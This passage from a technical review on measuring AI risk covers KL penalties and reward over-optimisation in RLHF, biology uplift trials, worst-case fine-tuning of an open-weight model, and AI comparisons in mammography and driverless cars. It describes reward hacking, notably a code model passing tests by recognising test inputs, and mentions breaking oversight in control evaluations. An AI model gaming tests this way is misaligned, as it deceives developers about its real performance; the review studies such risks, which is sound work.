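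How badly a KL limit can fail also depends on whether a reward model occasionally gives enormous scores. Kwa and colleagues scored 30,000 sequences of random tokens with each of two openly available reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. They also had a Llama chat model write 16,000 short texts and scored those with Starling.

The smaller model's scores for random tokens looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. It was unclear whether Starling's scores for random tokens had a heavy tail. One plot had an outlier that could indicate a heavy tail, but another estimate was consistent with a light one. Kwa and colleagues give more weight to the Llama texts because a chat model is a more realistic reference than random tokens.

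A sample of 16,000 texts shows little about scores that occur once in a million. Kwa and colleagues therefore also used a search method that changes tokens step by step to raise Starling's score. The best text it found scored only modestly above the average and was extraordinarily unlikely under the Llama model. A policy that produced this text 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats and would gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Restricting the model to the best-scoring 1 in 630,000 of its answers would produce the same divergence and gain far more reward. The search found no enormous score, but this doesn't prove that none exists.

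These results make the worst theoretical case less likely for the reward models tested, but they don't show that the KL penalty made those models safe to optimize. A light-tailed score suggests, but doesn't prove, that its error is light-tailed too. Kwa and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why RLHF has worked as well as it has with imperfect rewards.

### Tests of a calibrated ratio limit

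Prinster and colleagues' method uses records of a safe policy to set a cap on the likelihood ratio. They tested it on artificial puzzles that imitate protein design. The model proposes a sequence of 32 symbols, and the sequence scores higher the more of certain hidden patterns it contains. Some sequences are infeasible, which in a real laboratory might mean that cells can't produce the protein. The safe policy was a small language model trained on successful changes from an earlier search. In each later round, the experimenters trained the model further on the results so far, then applied the cap before drawing new proposals.

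Without the cap, the share of infeasible proposals quickly rose above 80%. The cap kept that share within the chosen tolerance α, and the scores still improved over time. When α was somewhat above 0.6, the capped policy slightly outperformed the uncapped one, probably because it wasted fewer attempts. An uncapped policy with 80% infeasible proposals gets 20 usable results from every 100 attempts, while one held to a tolerance of 0.7 gets at least 30 on average.

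A controlled risk of 0.6 would not ordinarily be called safe, but it is reasonable in a simulation, where an infeasible sequence wastes only one evaluation. In the file-management example, the same tolerance would let the program destroy something valuable in 60% of its tasks. The experiment shows that the method can enforce a limit the user chooses, but the user still has to choose one low enough for the harm in question.

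Prinster and colleagues used a stricter tolerance of 0.2 for a program that chooses which data to learn from. They used three data sets, on robot arms, aircraft wing noise and healthcare use, and marked some records as forbidden in such a way that a program looking for the most informative records tends to choose them. The cap kept violations at the target while the program's predictions improved, in some cases becoming more accurate than without the cap. One violation in five is still frequent, so these tests provide no direct evidence about rare accidents.

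Their third test concerns a more familiar kind of harm, false claims in medical answers. It removes claims whose confidence score is below a threshold set using past answers, and doesn't limit the policy's distance from a reference. For every target they tried, the share of remaining claims that were false was at or below the target. Filtering the output may therefore be more direct than keeping the whole policy near an older one when a confidence score can detect the harm.

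### Pessimistic rewards instead of a penalty

A KL penalty discourages every unusual answer, including good ones. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, try to correct the reward model instead. They repeatedly draw 64 answers from the reference and pick the one the reward model scores highest. They then train the reward model to score these picked answers lower relative to ordinary answers, while still requiring it to predict the human choices in the data. This lowers high scores that the data don't support.

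The experiment used models with 1 billion parameters to summarize online posts. A larger language model compared each summary with one written by a person. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's summary. It preferred the reference policy's summary to the human-written one 25.6% of the time.

| Reward model | KL penalty | Win rate | KL divergence (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
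| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Removing the penalty severely hurt performance with the ordinary reward model but improved the win rate by almost five points with the pessimistic one. The best result in the table is only 0.6 points better than ordinary training with a penalty, which is too little to rank the two methods. Still, the result shows that a policy 114 nats from its reference can write summaries about as good as those of a policy 9 nats away.

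Xu and colleagues also ran their own version of Huang and colleagues' chi-squared method, which in theory protects better against reward errors in the worst case than a KL penalty does. It showed no clear advantage over the KL penalty in these experiments. It won 39.2% of the comparisons, while the KL penalty won 40.2%. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, the chi-squared method scored 92.8, the KL penalty 91.8, and the pessimistic reward model without a penalty 98.3.

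A pessimistic score can also help when a developer uses best-of-N without training the policy. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers. The network predicts badly on answers unlike those it has seen, so a large prediction error suggests that the reward model may be unreliable on that answer. The researchers subtract a multiple of this error from the reward and choose the answer with the highest result.

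They drew up to 512 answers per problem from a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and checked whether the chosen answer was correct. Each cell gives the highest accuracy at any number of answers N, followed by the accuracy at N = 512.

| Test | Reward model alone | Pessimism alone | Both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% → 71.5% | 81.3% → 80.3% | 82.6% → 81.1% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 11.5% → 8.5% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 12.3% → 10.1% |
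| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% → 1.7% | 22.9% → 22.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |

At N = 512, all three selection rules cap the likelihood ratio at 512, but accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard was 1.7% under one rule and 22.1% under another. Most of this difference came from the scoring rule.

Yu and colleagues argue that keeping the whole distribution of selected answers near the reference is too conservative, because it penalizes all unusual answers equally, whether or not the reward model is likely to be wrong about them. But closeness to the reference may still matter. In their own results, the rule in the middle column, which ignores the reward and picks the answer that looks most typical, beat the reward model on all three tests. This makes sense when the reference's typical answers are often right. If the reference typically made a harmful mistake, the same rule would select that mistake.

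### Training without the KL term

Some developers also leave out the KL term in large-scale training for mathematics and programming, where a program can check the answers. A model may have to move far from its starting point to learn long chains of reasoning, and a checker seems harder to fool than a learned reward model. PPO and GRPO still limit how far each update moves the policy from the model just before that update, but many small updates can take it far from the original reference.

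Dropping the penalty gives up less of a guarantee than it might seem. In the summary experiment by Xu and colleagues, ordinary training with a penalty ended at a divergence of 9.2 nats from the reference. That limit alone would allow something the reference does once in a million tasks to happen in up to 71% of tasks. The penalty did prevent a collapse in average quality, which is what the win rates measure. Neither Xu and colleagues nor Wang and colleagues measured whether rare harms became more common as the divergence grew, so their results don't show whether a policy at 114 nats is more dangerous than one at 9.

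A KL term can still matter when there are several ways to earn the same reward. Suppose a developer trains a model to write programs, with a reward of 1 for passing a set of tests. The reference writes a correct program in 1% of attempts and cheats in 0.01%, by writing a program that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected outputs. Both kinds pass, so the exact solution with a KL penalty multiplies their probabilities by the same factor. Cheating programs remain about 1% of passing programs, however small the penalty is.

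Without the penalty, a model that always cheats gets the same reward as one that never does, so the outcome depends on the details of training. In this case, staying near the reference makes the model safer.

On a harder problem, the reference might write a correct program once in a million attempts and still cheat once in 10,000. About 99% of its passing programs would then be cheats, and a KL penalty would preserve that proportion too. With a small enough penalty, almost every program the trained model wrote would be a cheat. The penalty therefore helps least on problems the reference can hardly solve, which are also the problems where developers have the most to gain from further training.

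## Controlled tests of marginal risk: a new model against no AI and against existing models

The training experiments compare a policy with a reference model that engineers can run. For misuse risk, the reference is the world without the model, which nobody can run, so evaluators approximate it by giving one group of people the model and another group only older tools. The difference is called uplift, meaning how much more people can do with the model than with the tools they had before. A quicker method is to run the same tests on the new model and existing models.

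### From uplift to marginal risk

Uplift on a task is only part of a system's marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues divide the analysis into six steps. The table follows their example from February 2024, the use of openly available image models to make sexualized pictures of real people without their consent.

| Step | What they found |
| --- | --- |
| Threat | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of acquaintances and public figures. |
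| Existing risk | People have long used Photoshop for this. One Telegram bot with older technology produced over 100,000 images. |
| Existing defences | Platforms can remove the images, and a nonprofit coordinates removal across platforms. |
| Evidence of added risk | Users can tune open models to depict a specific person, which makes the task much easier for non-experts. Several real cases have caused clear harm. |
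| Ease of defending | Many models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can stop them spreading. Action against specially tuned models and against distribution is feasible. |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | People will go on misusing models that are already public, and small or encrypted platforms may escape moderation. |

Kapoor and colleagues conclude that open models add considerable risk here. Using the same steps, they find that the marginal risk is low for automated searches for software flaws. That conclusion assumes that defenders keep better access to the tools than attackers do and that stronger models don't upset the balance between the two, so it has to be checked again whenever models improve.

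Leaving out a step in the analysis can reverse its conclusion. For example, a language model that gives accurate information about dangerous pathogens may add little risk if the same information is already on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues found that six of the seven published misuse analyses they reviewed were incomplete. Those six may still be right about the danger, but on their own they don't show that open models increase it.

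The six steps start from a named threat, so, unlike a cap on the likelihood ratio, they can't cover harms nobody has thought of.

### Early uplift studies

Uplift studies supply evidence for the fourth step. Most of the early ones were about biology and tested planning on paper. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 classroom exercise in which chatbots gave non-scientists information that could be used for harm. The exercise had no control group, so it couldn't show what the same people would have found without a chatbot.

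The RAND Corporation, a research institute, randomly assigned 15 teams to plan a biological attack using either the internet alone or the internet and a language model. It found no significant difference in how viable the plans were (p = 0.64). With 15 teams, only a very large difference would have been statistically significant, and the models dated from the summer of 2023.

Anthropic's trials with beginners, by contrast, found notable uplift, which contributed to its decision to put Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards, according to *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026). The paper also criticizes earlier uplift studies for samples as small as 8 to 10 people. A large effect in a small trial can justify adding safeguards, since they have limited downsides even if the effect later turns out to be a fluke, but a null result from ten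 people is a poor reason to leave them out.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, conducted in a real laboratory. From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked on five tasks that together model how a laboratory produces a virus from a known genetic sequence.

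All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they were randomly split into two groups. One group of 77 had the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked, including the AI summaries in search results. Participants then had 39 four-hour sessions and no technical help from staff. The people who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

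Hong and colleagues preregistered completion of all three core tasks as the main outcome. Four of the 77 people with AI completed them (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). On cell culture, one of the core tasks, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the group without AI, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059).

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues afterwards fitted a statistical model that pools the results of all five tasks. The table gives the success rate with AI divided by the success rate without it.

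| Outcome | Ratio | 95% interval | Probability that AI helps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.79 | 0.24 to 2.62 | – |
| Core sequence, pooled model | 1.32 | 0.69 to 2.35 | 78% |
| A typical task, pooled model | 1.42 | 0.74 to 2.62 | 86% |

Slightly fewer AI users finished the core sequence, but the pooled estimate for it is above 1 because the statistical model also uses their better results elsewhere. Pooling is a reasonable use of scarce data, but Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

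### Why the trial doesn't show that AI made no difference

For a typical task, the trial's interval is compatible with AI users being anywhere from about a quarter less likely to succeed to more than two and a half times as likely. That range is too wide for the trial to count as evidence that language models don't help beginners in the laboratory.

A claim of no meaningful uplift needs a non-inferiority margin. Hong and colleagues didn't set one, because they designed the trial to detect help, not to rule it out. The claim would fail if the largest acceptable ratio were 2, but the data would support it for these models, users and tasks if that ratio were 3. The main outcome also has an upper limit of 2.62, which would mean about 17% of AI users finishing, compared with 6.6% of the internet group.

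The trial also had much less statistical power than planned. Hong and colleagues expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. At the rates they observed, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. Ruling out a doubling would take far more people. If the true completion rate were 6.6% in both groups, a trial would need roughly 600 people per group for a 90% chance of an interval that stays below 2.

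A task that nearly everyone fails can show little difference between groups, so Hong and colleagues also recorded how far each participant got. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This suggests that AI helped people get started and keep going, though the 21 results aren't independent, since anyone who reaches a late step has passed the earlier ones. It's unclear whether more of the AI group would have finished with more time.

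How much uplift matters depends on how it changes the risk of an actual outbreak. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift in a hypothetical future repeat of the trial with a doubling in the likelihood of an outbreak caused by people. On that view, the increase in risk is a good deal smaller than the uplift, presumably because laboratory skill is only one of the obstacles. Hong and colleagues' results are evidence against a fivefold uplift from mid-2025 models, but they don't rule out a smaller one that would still matter.

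The trial could overstate or understate the risk of real misuse. Participants didn't have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, and their models had no safety classifiers, so real beginners would face more obstacles. But 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to analyse, and a determined person might learn to use the models better. The models are also out of date. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems and had a researcher on the trial, counted four new frontier models launched during the trial.

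METR also values the trial because its internet group measured how much beginners could do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. A comparison that reports only the ratio leaves out this reference rate, which matters because doubling a 6.6% success rate adds far more successes than doubling a 0.1% rate.

### Answering questions and doing the work

Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift on tasks done at a computer. Their 57 beginners worked on eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those who could use models from the first half of 2025 were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). The low end of that interval is about as high as the top end of Hong and colleagues' interval.

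The two results don't conflict, because one measures accuracy on written problems and the other measures success at the bench. Participants in the laboratory trial named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single language model, and some laboratory skills may be easier to learn by watching than by reading. Anyone claiming low marginal risk therefore has to show which step holds attackers back, and can't just choose the test that gives the smaller number.

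In Zhang and colleagues' study, the models working alone often scored higher than the beginners using them. A trial with human participants measures the users' skill as well as the model's, and the users may get better with practice even if the model never changes. Running the model alone gives a useful second score, at least where it can do the whole task.

On three of the four problem sets with an expert baseline, the assisted beginners also beat experts who had only the internet. The experts had 15 to 30 minutes per question, so this comparison may overstate the beginners' advantage.

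Beginners may be the wrong people to test. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a 2026 review, suggests that people with some university training in biology may gain more from AI, because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Hong and colleagues found no sign that prior experience changed AI's effect on cell culture work, but nearly all their participants had very little experience. A result for beginners therefore doesn't set an upper limit on how much AI could help biology students, let alone professionals.

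### Fixing the threshold in advance

Gupta and colleagues tried to define material uplift before collecting data. They tested a pre-release model at Amazon with 527 people who had little technical training. Each wrote a plan for a fictional chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack. Some used only public tools such as a search engine, some used the model from the start, and some wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts then rated the plans without knowing which ones the model had influenced.

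The model counted as providing material uplift if the improvement on at least one measure was statistically significant after a correction for the number of comparisons and was at least 10% of the measure's range. Both conditions had to hold for new plans and for revised ones. By this standard, the model provided material uplift only in the radiological domain.

In all four domains, experts rated a substantial share of the model's instructions as expert-level, from 19% in the biological domain to 69% in the chemical one. An absolute test of these answers would have flagged a risk in every domain, but the comparison with public tools showed concerning uplift in only one.

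The rule has a weakness as a safety test, because under it a model counts as harmless until the data show otherwise. Suppose a model gives material uplift, and each of the two comparisons has an 80% chance of detecting it. If the comparisons are independent, the chance that both detect it is 64%. Each added condition reduces the risk of a false alarm but makes it more likely that a real danger is missed. Under a non-inferiority test, the developer would instead have to show that any uplift is below the 10% threshold.

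The same problem affects the retest. Amazon added safety training and updated its content filters, and Gupta and colleagues report that the model then no longer exceeded the thresholds. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the uplift has gone. The plans were also never carried out, so every rating is an expert's guess about what would have worked.

### A new model against an existing one

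If a model of similar ability is already public, a developer may argue that releasing another adds little risk. Comparing two models is also cheaper than comparing people with and without AI, but it measures only the difference between the models, which can be zero even when both help an attacker.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a trial the company ran before releasing its model Beam. A small number of beginners had five hours to write a plan for a dangerous laboratory task, using either Beam or Kimi K3, an existing model. They did no laboratory work. Reflection acknowledges the small sample and a significant outlier, and says it can conclude only that neither model offers material uplift.

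The conclusion that both models are harmless is stronger than the one it replaces, and a comparison can hardly support it if the sample is too small to tell the models apart. The claim would have to rest on the plans themselves, which Reflection scored against 14 requirements for success in a laboratory, but a few plans with an outlier among them are weak evidence for that too. Reflection is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models.

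### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

Anyone can retrain a model whose weights are public, so a test of the released version may only measure how well it refuses. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, therefore tested what an attacker could turn OpenAI's gpt-oss into before it was released. They trained a version to comply with harmful requests and to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. They assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and millions of dollars to spend on computing.

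They compared the result with three open-weight models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's own closed model, o3. The table shows how the version trained for biology performed.

| Biology test | Against open-weight models | Against o3 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tacit knowledge | Comparable to Kimi K2 | One point better |
| Laboratory protocols | Slightly better than DeepSeek | Worse |
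| Long written answers | No clear difference from any of the three | Worse |
| Troubleshooting | Significantly better | Worse |
| Average of four outside tests | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek with web browsing | Similar |

The outside tests, by the nonprofit SecureBio, didn't include Kimi K2 or Qwen3 Thinking, which came out too late. Wallace and colleagues conclude that gpt-oss might add a small amount of biological capability to what was already public, without advancing the frontier much. OpenAI considered the findings when it decided to release the model.

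The comparison with o3 supports a stronger claim than the comparison with the open models. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold in biology, the level at which a model could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If gpt-oss is no more capable than o3, it should be below the threshold too. This turns a relative guarantee into an absolute one that depends on OpenAI's judgement of o3. Showing that gpt-oss was no more capable than ChatGPT Agent, which OpenAI was treating as High in biology, would not have supported the same conclusion.

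Even so, equally capable models can pose different risks. OpenAI can monitor the use of o3 and block an account, but it has no control over copies of gpt-oss. Concordia AI and Z.AI argue in their *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of capability than a closed one.

No one had supplied a bound for the open-weight models. The comparison shows that gpt-oss added little to what attackers could already download. This is a claim only about marginal risk, and it would be equally true if DeepSeek R1-0528 were already dangerous.

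The comparison was also uneven, because Wallace and colleagues retrained gpt-oss for harm but not its rivals, and didn't give the rivals the same tools. They point out that they therefore underestimate what an attacker could do with the other models. The real gap between gpt-oss and its rivals was probably even smaller than the small one they measured, which strengthens OpenAI's conclusion. But the existing risk, which the study uses as its reference, was higher than the study measured.

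The opposite error would be more serious. A developer that puts little effort into training its own model for the test, but gets the most out of rival models, can make almost any release look harmless. Scores alone don't show how hard the testers tried, so readers need to know how much effort went into testing each model. Wallace and colleagues used OpenAI's best internal training methods, which is reassuring, although a later attacker may have better ones. Control evaluations compare a stronger model under oversight with a weaker trusted model working alone, so their results also depend on how good that baseline is and how hard the testers try to break the oversight.

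### Testing before an irreversible release

Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend both worst-case testing and comparison with existing tools before any frontier open-weight release, but they note that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with such baselines. One obstacle is time. According to METR, developers usually have a few days or weeks between finishing a model and planning its release, while the laboratory trial ran for eight weeks and took four people over a year to deliver. It cost $1.9 million, which is comparable to the cost of leading biology benchmarks.

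METR suggests running such trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster tests that developers apply to every model. This works if a developer can still tighten the safeguards after a bad result, which isn't possible once the weights are public. A developer can delay publishing the weights by releasing a model in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, citing the model's potential for harm as well as good. Z.AI first had vetted security partners test the model, then widened access, and released the weights only when the safety evaluations were complete. A laboratory trial could fit into a similar schedule if the developer is willing to withhold the weights until the results are in.

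## Comparisons with humans: medical screening, driving and AI agents

When an AI system takes over a job, the natural reference is the person who did it before. The strongest evidence that a system meets this human-parity standard comes from breast screening, where researchers ran a randomised trial with a margin they fixed in advance. The evidence for driverless cars comes from long crash records, without random assignment. For AI agents that replace human staff, the case for parity still rests mostly on argument.

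### A randomised trial of breast screening

In standard Swedish breast screening, two radiologists read every mammogram. Lund University notes that breast radiologists are in short supply, so a system that safely reduced the number of readings would be valuable. In the MASAI trial of AI-supported screening, researchers randomly assigned more than 105,000 women to double reading or AI-supported reading between April 2021 and December 2022. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports 53,043 women in the AI group and 52,872 in the double-reading group.

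The AI program scored each examination from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas in the images. One radiologist read examinations with a score of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Because a radiologist looked at every woman's images, the trial did not measure how the program would perform alone.

The danger in this arrangement is that a cancer with a low score gets one reader instead of two. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* found that, in older records, the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of screen-detected cancers. About 13% would therefore have lost their second reader.

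The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so they had to show that the rate with AI was less than 1.2 times the rate without it. The table gives the final results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026).

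| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers found at screening (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The upper end is below 1.2, so Gommers and colleagues concluded that AI-supported screening was non-inferior. The rates correspond to about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. By a rough calculation, two more in the AI group would have pushed the upper end above 1.2.

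The trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. ecancer, a cancer news site, reported that AI support reduces cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the confidence interval runs from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. An 18% increase on a rate of 1.76 per 1,000 would be about one extra interval cancer for every 3,200 women. Whether that possibility is acceptable depends on what the programme gains. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper, reports that AI support cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

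The higher sensitivity is statistically significant but should be interpreted with care. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.0 in the other group, but the AI group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore probably not have been diagnosed before the next screening round. Finding them early may have helped those women, but some of the cancers might never have caused harm, and detecting those also raises the measured sensitivity. The expert panel thinks the benefit is mostly real because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes.

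*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an interim safety analysis of the trial's first 80,033 participants. Detection was 6.1 per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, and both groups had a false-positive rate of 1.5%. The difference in detection narrowly missed statistical significance, but the analysis was meant to check that detection had not fallen.

The trial measured its reference, double reading by radiologists, at the same time and in the same screening programme as reading with AI. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on assuming that double reading still performs as it did in an earlier study, and the result is absolute as well as relative. The interval-cancer rate with AI was between 1.23 and 1.92 per 1,000, whatever double reading achieves elsewhere.

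Both figures apply to one version of one program and the radiologists who worked with it. The comparison of versions found that a newer release gave the top score to 93.5% of screen-detected cancers, up from 87.1%, but did no better on interval cancers. This result is reassuring about the software, but it can't show whether radiologists who have worked with AI for five years still read a low-scoring image as carefully as those in the trial did.

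### Crash records of driverless cars

Researchers compare the crash rates per mile of driverless cars and human drivers. Because nobody assigns trips at random to the two, the result depends on how researchers build the human benchmark. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities and publishes its mileage.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues, covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, the most of any peer-reviewed study, and sorts crashes into eleven types. According to the summary in *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, and injury crashes involving a single vehicle also fell significantly. An earlier study of 7.1 million miles found 80% fewer injury crashes and 55% fewer police-reported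 crashes than the human benchmark.

Waymo updates these comparisons on its website and explains how it builds the benchmark. It starts with police-reported crashes of passenger vehicles in the same cities, excludes crashes on freeways, and makes two adjustments.

The first adjustment is for location. Suppose a city has quiet streets with 2 injury crashes per million miles and busy streets with 6. Human drivers split their miles evenly between them, so the city's average is 4. If the driverless cars do 80% of their miles on the busy streets, a fair benchmark is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 6, or 5.2 crashes per million miles.

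The other adjustment is for unreported crashes. American regulators estimate that people don't report 32% of injury crashes to the police, so recorded crashes are only 68% of the total and the benchmark must be multiplied by 1/0.68, or about 1.47. Waymo makes this correction for injuries in general but not for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% below the human benchmark of 3.77. That benchmark includes a correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, it would be about 2.56 and the reduction about 74%, so Waymo's crash rate is lower either way.

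### An outside check

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) has provided an outside check on Waymo's account of its own safety. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a preprint submitted to a journal, compares about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024 with 222 billion miles driven by humans. The researchers still had to rely on Waymo for its mileage.

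Waymo had to report almost any contact, including scrapes that a human driver would ignore, so Teoh and colleagues read the description of each incident and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. The table shows how much the comparison depends on that judgement. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles.

| Waymo incidents counted | Number | Per million miles | Against human drivers |
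| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clearly reportable | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Clearly or possibly reportable | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
| All driverless incidents in the sample | 372 | 7.4 | 83% higher |

Teoh and colleagues use the middle row. The bottom row is unfair to Waymo because it compares all of Waymo's crashes, however minor, with only the human crashes that police recorded. The true figure may even be better than 68%. Only 68% of the incidents they judged clearly reportable had any police involvement on record, so they may have counted Waymo crashes that would have gone unreported with a human driver.

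The overall result is well supported, but several of the results by crash type are not. In the next table, a rate ratio of 1 means the same rate as human drivers.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Rate ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 64 | 0.32 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 0.19 | 0.11 to 0.32 |
| Rear-ending another vehicle | 2 | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.37 |
| Being rear-ended | 13 | 0.60 | 0.35 to 1.03 |
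| Side impact or angle | 23 | 0.39 | 0.26 to 0.59 |
| Single vehicle | 4 | 0.15 | 0.06 to 0.40 |
| Pedestrian | 1 | 0.24 | 0.03 to 1.69 |
| Cyclist | 3 | 1.19 | 0.38 to 3.69 |

The data include only three cyclist crashes, so they are compatible with Waymo's cars being anywhere from much safer around cyclists than human drivers to more than three times as dangerous.

The injury figure also slightly overstates the cars' safety, because in 31 of the 64 crashes the Waymo vehicle had no one inside to injure. Empty cars do reduce the risk per mile, but passengers care about the risk per trip. If half of all the miles were empty, the rate would be 0.56 injury crashes per million occupied miles, still 62% below the human rate of 1.49.

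Two reasonable benchmarks for human driving can differ widely. For San Francisco, the IIHS figure from Teoh and colleagues is 1.27 injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo's is 6.71. The correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5. Much of the rest is probably geography, since the IIHS figure covers the whole urbanised area while Waymo's is weighted towards the streets where its cars drive. Waymo's cars have fewer injury crashes on either benchmark, by 76% on the IIHS figures and 90% on Waymo's. If the cars had been only slightly safer than people, the choice of benchmark could have determined whether they appeared safer at all.

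Other companies can't make even this comparison in public, because they release little or no mileage data. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* instead compares the mix of crash types, which requires no mileage and covers every company that has to file reports. This method can't establish that the cars crash no more often than people, because a car that crashed twice as often in every category would have the same mix as human drivers.

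In IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's president, David Harkey, says that the cars are safer than human drivers "on a limited scale". The limits include the cities studied, the exclusion of freeways, and the software in use at the time. When a fleet updates its software every few weeks, its crash record comes from cars that differed somewhat from those now on the road.

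### Counting deaths

Crashes are common enough to count. Deaths are much rarer, and Kalra and Paddock's estimates of the necessary mileage start from a simple calculation. Suppose human drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the American rate in 2013. If a driverless car had exactly that rate, the chance of no deaths in n miles would be

(1 − 0.0000000109)^n

If a fleet has the human death rate of 0.0000000109 per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death falls to 5% when n is about 3.0/0.0000000109, or 275 million. Driving 275 million miles without a death is therefore enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a fleet's death rate is below the human one. The distance needed rises to about 435 million miles if there has been one death, and about 578 million if there have been two.

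Even a much safer car would find it hard to pass the test of driving 275 million miles without a death. A car with half the human death rate would average 1.5 deaths over that distance and have only a 22% chance of none.

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are close to the threshold, but its published comparison counts deaths together with serious injuries. Waymo reports 95% fewer of these crashes than the benchmark, or about 3 where human drivers would have had 58. This is strong evidence about serious harm in general, but it supports a claim about deaths only if the cars reduce fatal crashes by about as much as other serious ones.

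Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million miles, but this is weak evidence that Waymo has a lower fatal crash rate than human drivers. Human drivers on comparable roads were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles. At that rate, 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected in 50 million miles, and a fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers would have none about a third of the time.

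A safety comparison needs fewer miles when it covers less severe crashes or when the true difference is larger. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that 6.1 million miles of self-driving with a trained operator on board were enough to detect moderate to large differences in the two lowest severity classes, but not in severe crashes.

The human death rate also changes, and it is easier for a machine to count as safe when people drive more recklessly. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the rate rose from 1.11 to 1.37 per 100 million miles during the pandemic, partly because some people drove faster, drove impaired or didn't wear seat belts. That rise cut the number of death-free miles a fleet needs to count as safe from 270 million to 219 million.

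### The average driver or a careful one

Average human crash rates include crashes by drunk, distracted and aggressive drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) covered the IIHS study under a headline that called the human bar "way too low". Teoh and colleagues themselves say that a lower crash rate than humans doesn't make a deployment "safe", and they distinguish how people drive from how well a person could drive. In *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020), Waymo had already rejected a comparison with drivers at their worst and looked for the behaviour of a "nominal safe driver".

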